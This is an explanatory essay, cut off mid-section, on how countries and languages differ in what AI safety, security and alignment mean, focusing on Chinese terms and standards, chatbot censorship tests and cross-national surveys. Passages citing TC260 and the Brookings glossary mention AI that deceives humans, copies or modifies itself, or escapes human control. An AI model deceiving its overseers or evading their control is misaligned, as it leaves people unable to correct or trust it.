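# How countries and cultures differ in what they mean by AI safety and alignment, and in what they want from them

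## The terms being compared and what counts as a culture

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act on the intentions or values of some person or group. Governments, companies and researchers in many countries use both terms, but they disagree about which harms count and whose values a system should follow. The same chatbot can easily be used in many countries, so an answer that follows one country's rules may break another's.

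For example, Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, written for the German broadcaster DW, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in English whether Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, is a sovereign state. The chatbot replied in 662 words, describing the island as independent in practice but without wide legal recognition. Seconds later, "Let's talk about something else" replaced the reply. When asked the same question in Chinese, the chatbot gave Beijing's official position that Taiwan has always been an inseparable part of China.

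Chinese rules would probably class the deleted text as unsafe. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 safety risks in AI training data and output, including "incitement of separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability". The list does not name Taiwan, but an answer that treats the island as an independent state easily fits this category. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. Developers must also keep at least 500 test questions that a model should not refuse, including questions about China's political system and history. The standard came after Li's test, so it cannot by itself explain the deletion.

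In September 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* counts censorship of answers among the shortcomings, and reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST is not a neutral judge, and its announcement includes a statement by the US commerce secretary that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, the American and Chinese governments clearly want opposite things from the same answers.

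### Safety, security, alignment and fairness

English-speaking engineers often distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intended the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example from telecommunications, a checksum (a short number computed from the message) lets the receiver detect errors caused by noise on the line, but not deliberate changes by someone who also computes a new checksum to match. Detecting those changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but open to hackers, and a medical system may be secure against intruders but unsafe because of its biases.

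Misuse is hard to place in this division. Lin and colleagues classify tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code as a security problem, but they acknowledge that the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts malicious use under safety. In common usage, then, AI security means protection against deliberate attack on AI systems or deliberate misuse of them, and it overlaps with safety wherever people get hurt. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security.

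The word "alignment" has several meanings. Developers often mean a kind of training in which people compare a model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Researchers who worry about future systems mean the harder problem of keeping a highly capable AI's goals compatible with human interests even when people can no longer check its work directly. Social scientists often mean a measure of how closely a model's stated opinions match those of a population.

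*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) measures how closely a model's survey answers match an individual's. It puts each question to the model 20 times and takes the most frequent answer, *m*. For a person who gave the answer *p* to a question with *R* answer options, the alignment score is 1 − |*p* − *m*| / *R*. If the person chose 2 on a five-option scale and the model chose 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Averaging over all the questions gives one figure for that person and that model. Even opposite ends of a five-option scale score 0.2, so a middling figure reflects less agreement than it seems to. A high score shows that the model agrees with particular people, not that it is harmless or that those people are right. Anyone who calls a model "aligned" therefore needs to specify with whom.

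Fairness is the standard people use to judge whether an AI system treats individuals or groups justly. Computer scientists tend to define it as a numerical condition. For a system that flags welfare claims for fraud checks, one such condition is that it flags the same share of claimants in every ethnic group. Another is that it flags the same share of honest claimants in every group. A system can meet either condition and fail the other, and people can't determine by calculation which one justice requires.

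### How much AI safety covers

Even within English-language research, people disagree about what AI safety covers. The philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines two narrow definitions and argues for a broad one.

One definition, called the Catastrophic Conception, limits AI safety wholly or mainly to disasters that future systems might cause, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. On this view, a chatbot that leaks medical records is a problem for another field. The Engineering Conception places AI safety within safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce the total risk. It includes work on bias and privacy loss if the researcher uses engineering methods, but excludes proposals to license the largest models and philosophical work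 on whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They are asking which concept would be best to have, and do not claim that researchers already use the term this way consistently. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together and whether using it would help reduce harm.

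On the first purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical safety work uses existing models and applies to both small and large harms. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contains both, so a boundary between "social" and "catastrophic" harm would separate problems that have the same cause. On the second, they imagine three research communities, one for each conception. The community with the broad conception supports whatever prevents the most harm and consults whoever knows how to prevent it. The other two exclude some useful projects and knowledgeable people without considering them. They also suspect that a narrow definition would suit companies that want to talk about safety while resisting regulation.

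They argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority in so broad a field, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. That holds if funders can compare a small chance of disaster with a certain, everyday injury. If they cannot, they may come to favour the harms that are easiest to count, and a protected budget for catastrophic risk could work better than open competition.

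The broad conception has a more important limit for comparisons between countries, which is that it does not settle what counts as harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety research assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that its occurrence can be measured; work that questions those assumptions often falls outside the field. China's standard easily fits their definition. Its drafters set out to prevent 31 risks, including gender discrimination, infringement of privacy, defamation and separatism. A critic who wants to remove separatism from the list can accept the same definition of safety while disagreeing about what harms people.

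### Three kinds of difference between countries

Some differences are about what "safety" means. If two ministers sign a declaration in favour of AI safety, but one is thinking of machines that escape human control and the other of illegal content, they have agreed on less than it appears. The best evidence of such differences comes from translations, laws and official documents.

Other differences are in priorities. People in two countries may both regard job losses and faked videos as harms of AI but rank them in opposite order. Surveys can detect this if respondents understood the question in the same way.

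People who share a definition and a ranking may still judge the same output differently. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) describes a Turkish court order blocking some content from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The authorities said Grok had insulted President Tayyip Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. In the United States, insulting the president is ordinarily lawful speech. To study such judgments more systematically, researchers pay raters to label the same AI output as safe or unsafe, then compare the labels.

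A single survey figure can mix all of these. If 70 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another call AI unsafe, the gap may come from the translation, from the harms respondents had in mind, or from different judgments of the same behaviour. A better translation would close only the first kind of gap.

### Country, language and culture

A country is a territory with a government and laws. A court order in Turkey and a technical standard in China show what a state demands, but they are poor evidence of what Turkish or Chinese people think. A language often crosses national borders. Mandarin, for example, is the main language of both mainland China and Taiwan, whose governments dispute the question that Li put to DeepSeek. A culture consists of values, norms and habits that people share and pass on, and those people may be only part of a country's population or may live in several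 countries.

Tests of chatbots show why language and country should be considered separately. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that the same model's answers matched about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared Chinese models with models from elsewhere on 145 political questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese models and the others was larger than the gap between the languages. The gap between models shrank on less sensitive questions, which counts against a purely technical or commercial explanation. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

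None of this measures a culture, and even models from the same country can differ. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and scored how favourable each description was. The descriptions differed between world regions and between languages, but American models also differed among themselves on progressive values.

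### The Inglehart–Welzel map

To measure culture, many researchers use the World Values Survey, a series of interviews about religion, family, politics and trust that began in 1981 and now covers most of the world's population. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map on which each country is a point.

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country sits low on it if many respondents say that God is important in their lives, are very proud of their nation, want more respect for authority, consider abortion never justifiable and value obedience and faith in children over independence. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. A country is on the survival side if many respondents put economic and physical security first, report being less happy, distrust other people, reject homosexuality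 and would not sign a petition. To place a country, the researchers average its respondents' answers, then reduce the averages to two coordinates using factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies questions whose answers rise and fall together.

Sweden lies near the corner where secular-rational and self-expression values are both strong. The United States shares the emphasis on self-expression but is more traditional than most rich countries. Russia combines fairly secular answers with survival values. Inglehart and Welzel also drew lines around groups of neighbouring points and gave the groups names such as Protestant Europe, Confucian, Latin America and African-Islamic. Some studies use these cultural zones to predict how raters will label AI output. Inglehart and Welzel based the lines partly on their knowledge of religious and colonial history, and other lines through the same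 points would be defensible.

The questions behind the map are not about AI, and the map has no axis for laws, censorship or experience with technology. Above all, it leaves out the variation within each country. Suppose that 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another find a certain chatbot answer harmful. A map based on that question would place the two countries well apart. Yet if one person were picked at random from each country, the two would agree 48 percent of the time. Another 16 percent of the time, only the person from the second country would find the answer harmful, the reverse of the difference between the national averages.

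Scholars disagree about how large that internal variation is. Wightman and colleagues cite some who find that values vary much more within countries than between them, and others who defend nations as powerful cultural units. Their own study partly supports both views. It compared the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel with those of ten AI models. The average alignment score differed by about 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria, more than between any two groups defined by education, income, religion or another personal characteristic. When the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social make-up, the differences between countries barely changed. Yet country alone accounted for only 7 to 28 percent of the variation between individuals, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics still left more than half of the variation unexplained.

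The result also depended on the questions. For most of the models, country explained much less on 21 items about abstract personal values than on the full set, which included practical and political matters. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may partly capture a country's political climate and media. Opinions about AI could easily be shaped by recent news as much as by inherited values, in which case a country's place on the map would be a weak guide to them.

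## How the word safety changes meaning in translation, with China as the main case

Researchers who compare opinions about AI safety between countries first have to translate the phrase. English is one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security, according to *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Its only example is Chinese, and everyday phrases from other languages only partly support the claim.

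| Language | Road safety | National security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | jiaotong anquan | guojia anquan | wangluo anquan |
| German | Verkehrssicherheit | nationale Sicherheit | Cybersicherheit |
| French | sécurité routière | sécurité nationale | cybersécurité |
| Hindi | sadak suraksha | rashtriya suraksha | saibar suraksha |
| Swahili | usalama barabarani | usalama wa taifa | usalama wa mtandao |
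| Japanese | kōtsū anzen | kokka anzen hoshō | saibā sekyuriti |
| Korean | gyotong anjeon | gukga anbo | saibeo boan |

Speakers of Chinese, German, Hindi and Swahili use one noun throughout and rely on the neighbouring words to show which danger they mean. German engineers who need a sharper distinction often borrow the English words. French has a second noun, *sûreté*, but industries use the pair in opposite ways. In civil aviation, *sécurité* means preventing accidents and *sûreté* means protecting against attack, while in the nuclear industry *sûreté* means preventing accidents. Korean has a different word in each column, so English is less unusual than the Center for AI Policy suggests.

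Japanese speakers use *anzen*, written with the same characters as Chinese *anquan* (安全), for protection from accidents. They add *hoshō* ("guarantee") for national security and borrow the English word for computer security. When the Japanese government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2024, it used the English word "safety" (*sēfuti*) in the name. Another word, *anshin*, means peace of mind, and Japanese officials often promise *anzen* and *anshin* together. A driverless bus with an excellent accident record has *anzen* even if passengers are too afraid to board it, which would show a lack of *anshin*. A survey that asks whether AI gives people *anshin* measures whether they feel reassured, which an English question about safety may not.

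### One Chinese word for two kinds of danger

The general Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Chinese engineers can still tell accidents from attacks, and they have fixed compounds for some of the differences, such as *gongneng anquan* (functional safety) and *xinxi anquan* (information security). Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), distinguishes the two meanings by the direction of the harm. Safety is about a system damaging its surroundings, and security is about threats in the surroundings damaging the system.

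Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, gives the example of a developer who claims that a self-driving car can handle every hazard its engineers have identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs code that changes how the car perceives the road. This security failure invalidates the safety claim. If the review documents use *anquan* for both safety and security, the reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for evidence about the signature check. English terms for such interactions also become almost useless in Chinese. "Security-informed safety", for example, becomes "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

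Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保) for security. Chinese speakers already use the word for guarding people and buildings. Existing laws and standards would keep their names, while new papers, textbooks and engineering documents would use *anbao*. Zhao concedes that the strongest objection is settled usage, since *anquan* already appears in the names of China's cybersecurity and data laws. Political censorship also has no obvious place in the proposal, because a chatbot that discusses Taiwanese independence has neither broken down nor been attacked.

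Until Chinese authors adopt a distinction between safety and security, translators have to choose for them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University that translates many Chinese documents, varies its English wording within its translation of a single set of government AI guidelines. Other analysts write "safety/security" where the context doesn't show which is meant.

### How alignment and loss of control translate

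Chinese researchers usually translate "alignment" as *duiqi* (对齐), which literally means bringing things into line, such as text along a page margin. Office workers also use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. The word conveys adjusting one thing to match another, but it lacks the political sense of the English word, which also describes countries siding with allies. An English speaker can therefore easily ask whom an AI system is aligned with. Chinese speakers use an unrelated word, *jiemeng*, for forming an alliance.

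The longer phrase *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), or "value alignment", specifies that values should match, but not whose. It also leaves out acting on someone's intentions, the other half of the usual definition of alignment. *Jiazhi* is part of the Chinese phrase for "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list, so "value alignment" can easily include training a chatbot to follow that list.

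The Chinese word for "misalignment" can be one that doesn't contain *duiqi* (对齐), the word for "alignment". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual text from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses *shipei* (失配, "mismatch") where the English version has "misalignment". A search of Chinese texts for *duiqi* will miss warnings that use *shipei* instead.

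The glossary grew out of unofficial talks on AI and national security that the center and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), the participants found early on that a lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other, and each side began writing its own glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has no entry for safety, security or alignment, but it defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because the system deceives them or copies itself.

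Tsinghua CISS found no established Chinese definition of loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) for AI and proposed one. Under its definition, control is lost if the system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended, or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is broader than the American definition. It covers a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn, even if its operator can stop it at any time.

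Chinese policy documents also use *shikong* for losing control of dangerous information. The glossary quotes an official warning about "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might obtain from an AI system. This can happen even if the AI follows instructions. Two governments that promise to prevent loss of control would need to check whether they mean control of the AI or of the information.

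The choice of words can also serve the speaker's interests. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS argues that OpenAI's emphasis on "alignment with human goals" reflects both a real technical problem and the company's research strengths. It argues similarly that Europe, which has experience in regulating data, prefers to talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, while China challenges Western dominance of the subject by calling AI safety a global public good.

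### *Anquan* in Chinese policy documents

*AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and remedies from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The English title uses "safety", one heading uses "safety and security risks", and an entry on "content safety" covers threats to "ideological security". TC260 supplied the English text itself, so these shifts in vocabulary did not come from outside translators.

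The risks are just as varied. Some, such as biased or invented answers, are common complaints about chatbots. Another is that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off chips and software, so an American trade measure counts as an AI safety risk. TC260 also lists the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", changes in traditional views on employment, fertility and education, and help with making weapons of mass destruction. The last entry is an AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. Quoting only part of the list can make Chinese AI safety look like either Californian AI safety research or censorship.

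TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The second version has more than 30 measures for people who develop, deploy and use AI. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and operators should keep logs.

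The new version also covers more risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty and note new or longer passages on job losses, weapons, and models that anyone can download and modify. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, and TC260 suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, because the first version quickly led to domestic standards. If they are right, the framework is better evidence of official thinking than a document written to impress foreigners would be.

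On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed a set of voluntary commitments on *anquan* from an industry alliance. The Chinese title uses the single word *anquan* where the English version has "safety and security", as the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, points out, so an English reader sees two subjects.

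*AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that the companies agreed to fund safety teams, test their models by trying to provoke bad behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, let outsiders examine their work, and support research on the most advanced systems. A government-affiliated think tank asked them to report on their progress by March 2025. The commitments are non-binding, like the similar ones that AI companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul text puts more emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risks.

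The generative AI standard with its 31 risks has more force. It is formally a recommendation, but the China Media Project explains that companies must register a model with the internet regulator before launching it, and that the model must meet the regulator's standards. Chinese authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, according to the translation of the text by the Standardization Administration of China, although some accounts date it to March. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, in addition to the 500 that a model should not refuse, and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover every language and type of output that the service offers.

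The Chinese drafters gave an earlier version of these rules an English title with "security requirements". CSET changed this to "safety" because it thought the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. Yet in a note on the Standardization Administration of China's later draft, CSET described the main aim as stopping AI from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. "Safety" is probably still the closer word, since AI can generate much of this content without an attacker, but it makes a censorship rule look at first like accident prevention.

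The rules contain both, as did a 2024 predecessor that CSET translated. Another set of Chinese rules, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, covers people's physical safety, disinformation and content unflattering to China.

### Growing agreement or political control

Some analysts read these documents as a sign that Chinese officials increasingly share the Western concern about catastrophic AI risks. Others think the shared word "safety" hides a programme of political control.

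*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and leading experts in the two countries, using search terms that included *duiqi* for the Chinese ones. People in both countries warned of AI that improves itself rapidly or escapes human control. Only the Chinese material included warnings about content that violates socialist values. Because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not aim to be systematic, they could show that such concern existed but not how common it was. Their finding that China had no plans for a safety institute was out of date within months.

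The case for growing agreement depends partly on a close reading of official wording. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) writes that Chinese leaders had long called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but in contexts that suggested they meant national security and Chinese control over the technology. By contrast, the initiative President Xi Jinping introduced in October 2023 called for AI to remain under *human* control.

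In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for an oversight system for AI *anquan*. Sheehan concludes from the surrounding text that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship. The clause comes in a subsection on public safety, after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, while AI-generated content appears briefly in a separate section. Later official commentary was less clear. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the Party's newspaper called for research on the safety of the most advanced models.

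Similar placements followed in February 2025. Concordia AI reported that the Party's Politburo discussed AI risks alongside disaster prevention and food and drug safety, and that a revised national emergency plan listed AI safety with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. This is decent evidence that *anquan* in these texts is about more than speech, though it does not show that officials have the same disasters in mind as Western researchers. Concordia AI also describes an essay from a think tank close to China's security authorities that counts developing AI more slowly than other countries as a security risk. Many Western researchers who fear catastrophe want to slow AI development, which can itself be unsafe under this meaning of *anquan*.

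Alex Colville of the China Media Project makes the opposing case. Colville points out that the standard puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks, and examines sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. In these, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge had contributed to the standard, so Colville infers that they probably understood "AI safety and security" in the pledge as putting the Party's political security first.

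Colville tested three Chinese models by asking them to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek praised the government's efforts and recommended no programmes. Alibaba's model suggested some, including government-sponsored ones, and talked about national unity. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had gone through a "democratization process".

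Colville reported a small test of three models on a couple of questions, with no comparison with foreign models. Pan and Xu's comparison on 145 political questions is stronger evidence that Chinese models avoid such subjects. The sample questions also supplement the standard and are not part of its text.

The inference that the pledge was only about political content is weaker still, and probably wrong. A company can test a model both for separatist content and for help with weapons. According to Concordia AI, the think tank that followed up on the pledge referred the companies to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are both policies on catastrophic risk.

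### Whether both readings can be true

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sheehan and Singer accept that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. Their evidence of new concerns comes mostly from voluntary guidance, while Colville's evidence comes mostly from a mandatory standard. Both sides can therefore be right, because political control can dominate enforcement while the government's advisers give more attention to catastrophic risk in their plans.

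Sometimes both concerns appear in one document. Wasil and Durgin quote the 2024 generative AI requirements in which TC260 tells companies to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. In the same document, TC260 tells companies to suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

Leading Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, in Paris in February 2025. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and describes it as a research network. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test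 models itself. Some member institutions do run tests, ranging from whether a model produces output that the government considers harmful to China's image to whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals.

Singer and colleagues conclude that several of the association's leading experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably supports the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The association may not keep its role, since Geopolitechs expects a new international organisation promoted by China to replace it.

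Some Chinese writers see no conflict between the two concerns. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the 2025 framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A government that values control has its own reason to fear uncontrollable AI because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. Other countries can agree with China about that danger while disagreeing about free speech.

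Evidence from 2026 points the same way. AI safety entered China's Five-Year Plan for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan sets domestic policy until 2030 and influences what officials work on, so including AI safety there carries more weight than a technical committee's advice. But the plan still uses the word *anquan*, which officials can interpret in either sense when they carry out the plan.

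In May 2026 TC260 published "ethics-safety" guidelines that call for human leadership over AI systems. The term "ethics-safety" extends *anquan* to ethics as well. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that the guidelines are for reference. SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), a translation from a European standards project in China, adds that they will be updated regularly.

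The same month, the Chinese and American presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian, who takes part in the unofficial talks with Brookings, writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that many experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading. Participants in such talks are probably more concerned about shared risks than most officials are, so their agreement, though real, is weak evidence of how regulators will act.

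A harder test would be whether China's regulator refuses to register a model because it helps users make weapons or evades human oversight. Concordia AI reported that in early 2025 TC260 was planning standards on loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone had begun drafting a proposed guide to safeguards. The case for growing agreement will be much stronger if regulators enforce such standards as strictly as the rules on political content.

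### English usage has moved too

English usage is too unsettled to be a fixed standard for judging Chinese. Lin and colleagues complain that technical and policy writers often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably. Governments have also changed their preferred word. The British government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

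The new name came with a narrower official focus on harms that have a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the Center for AI Policy. The new scope explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. The group objected that focusing only on misuse is like worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. However, the institute still studied whether models might escape human control. The American institute also lost "safety" from its name in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

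These changes complicate the claim that China is moving towards a Western idea of AI safety. While Chinese officials were adding loss of control to documents about *anquan*, the British government was making national security and crime the focus of its institute's work. The institute's change of name can be lost in Chinese, because *anquan* is the usual translation for both the old name and the new one. Zhao opens the argument for *anbao* with this example.

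## How surveys compare countries, and where the comparison fails

To compare countries, a pollster has to define AI, word the question, translate it, find respondents, record their answers and weight the results. A problem at any step can make two countries look different even when their people think alike.

In September 2026 two American polling organisations published surveys of 37 countries within a week of each other. The Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's countries. The two results are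 compatible, since someone can enjoy using AI and still expect it to destroy jobs, but either headline alone would give a misleading idea of world opinion.

### Defining AI

Gallup set out to measure attitudes to AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll. It first tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, as Lau and Nugroho describe in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. In these cognitive interviews, held in November and December 2025, local interviewers asked people what they understood each question to mean and how they arrived at their answers. Interviews with so few people can reveal misunderstandings, but not how common they are.

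Most participants took "AI" to mean chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart home devices and systems businesses use to make predictions, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". A survey can therefore compare opinions of different things. If people in one country think of a homework chatbot and people in another think of police facial recognition, the second country may look more hostile to AI even if both would judge each product the same way.

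Gallup tried defining AI as technology that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but this confused people more than it helped them. Its final definition lists common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and names specific tools, which vary by country. Respondents are more likely to understand this definition, but their answers now depend partly on the reputation of the named tools. The definition also directs attention to generative AI, so the answers reveal little about people's views of AI that screens job applicants or flags welfare claims.

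Gallup first asks whether people have heard of AI, and skips the questions about attitudes if they haven't. This avoids collecting opinions from people who have none, but it can change which country looks more worried. Suppose 95 percent of adults in one country have heard of AI and 40 percent of those are worried, while in another 50 percent have heard of it and 60 percent of those are worried. The second country has the larger share of worried people among those who have heard of AI, but the first has the larger share among all adults, at 38 percent compared with 30 percent.

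### Wording the question

American survey results from 2025 show how much wording can matter. Ipsos (2025), a market research company, asked people whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In the United States, 42 percent agreed and 41 percent disagreed. A few months later, the Pew Research Center asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Fifty percent were more concerned than excited, 10 percent more excited than concerned, and 38 percent equally excited and concerned.

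The third answer explains only part of the gap. If the people who chose it had split evenly between the other two, concern would still have led excitement by 69 percent to 29. Even if all of them had chosen excitement, concern would have been slightly ahead.

In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven looked for an explanation in what respondents had in mind. On 30 October 2025 it put the Ipsos statement to a census-matched sample of 500 American adults, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62 percent agreed that the benefits were greater and 10 percent disagreed. Among the other 36 percent of the sample, who had also considered effects on society, such as job losses, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

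This could easily produce a false difference between countries. In Second Raven's sample, 50 percent agreed and 20 percent disagreed. If each group in another country held the same opinions as in this sample, but 64 percent of people thought about society instead of 36 percent, about 42 percent would agree and about 29 percent would disagree.

The replication suggests a cause for the gap between Ipsos and Pew but doesn't confirm it. Second Raven didn't ask Pew's question, and its result of 50 to 20 is quite far from Ipsos's result with the same statement. People also described their thinking after they had answered, so some may have chosen reasons to fit their answers. A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of the two questions, and ask some to think about themselves and others to think about society.

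Other American surveys do support the distinction between self and society. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 48.6 percent of respondents considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1 percent considered it that risky for themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked about benefits and drawbacks, as Ipsos had, but "for society". Of the respondents, 36 percent thought the drawbacks were greater, 25 percent thought the benefits were, 20 percent considered them about equal, and 19 percent didn't know.

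Pollsters can change a survey's result by changing the question, but only within limits. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Negative answers were more common than positive ones in all five. The share of positive answers ranged from 9 percent, where people could choose a middle answer, to 34 percent, where they had to say whether AI would do more good or more harm. Roser used only surveys with probability samples, in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection. The even split that Ipsos found among "online adults under age 75" may therefore have as much to do with its sample as with its question.

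In Britain, two surveys from May 2023 gave opposite results. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that YouGov found 19 percent of adults optimistic about AI's overall impact and 35 percent pessimistic. The UK's Office for National Statistics asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 0 to 10, and 41 percent gave a score above the midpoint while 27 percent gave one below it. A researcher comparing France with Britain could find the British more negative or more positive than the French, depending on which British survey was used.

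A forced choice can also exaggerate small differences. If everyone in one country were 55 percent hopeful about AI and everyone in another 45 percent hopeful, a question that made them choose between hope and worry would record everyone in the first as hopeful and everyone in the second as worried. Gallup tested a question asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, and many participants refused to pick one. An Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British one was worried about other people's jobs, especially those of young workers, but less about their own prospects. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes/no questions about each feeling.

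### Translating it

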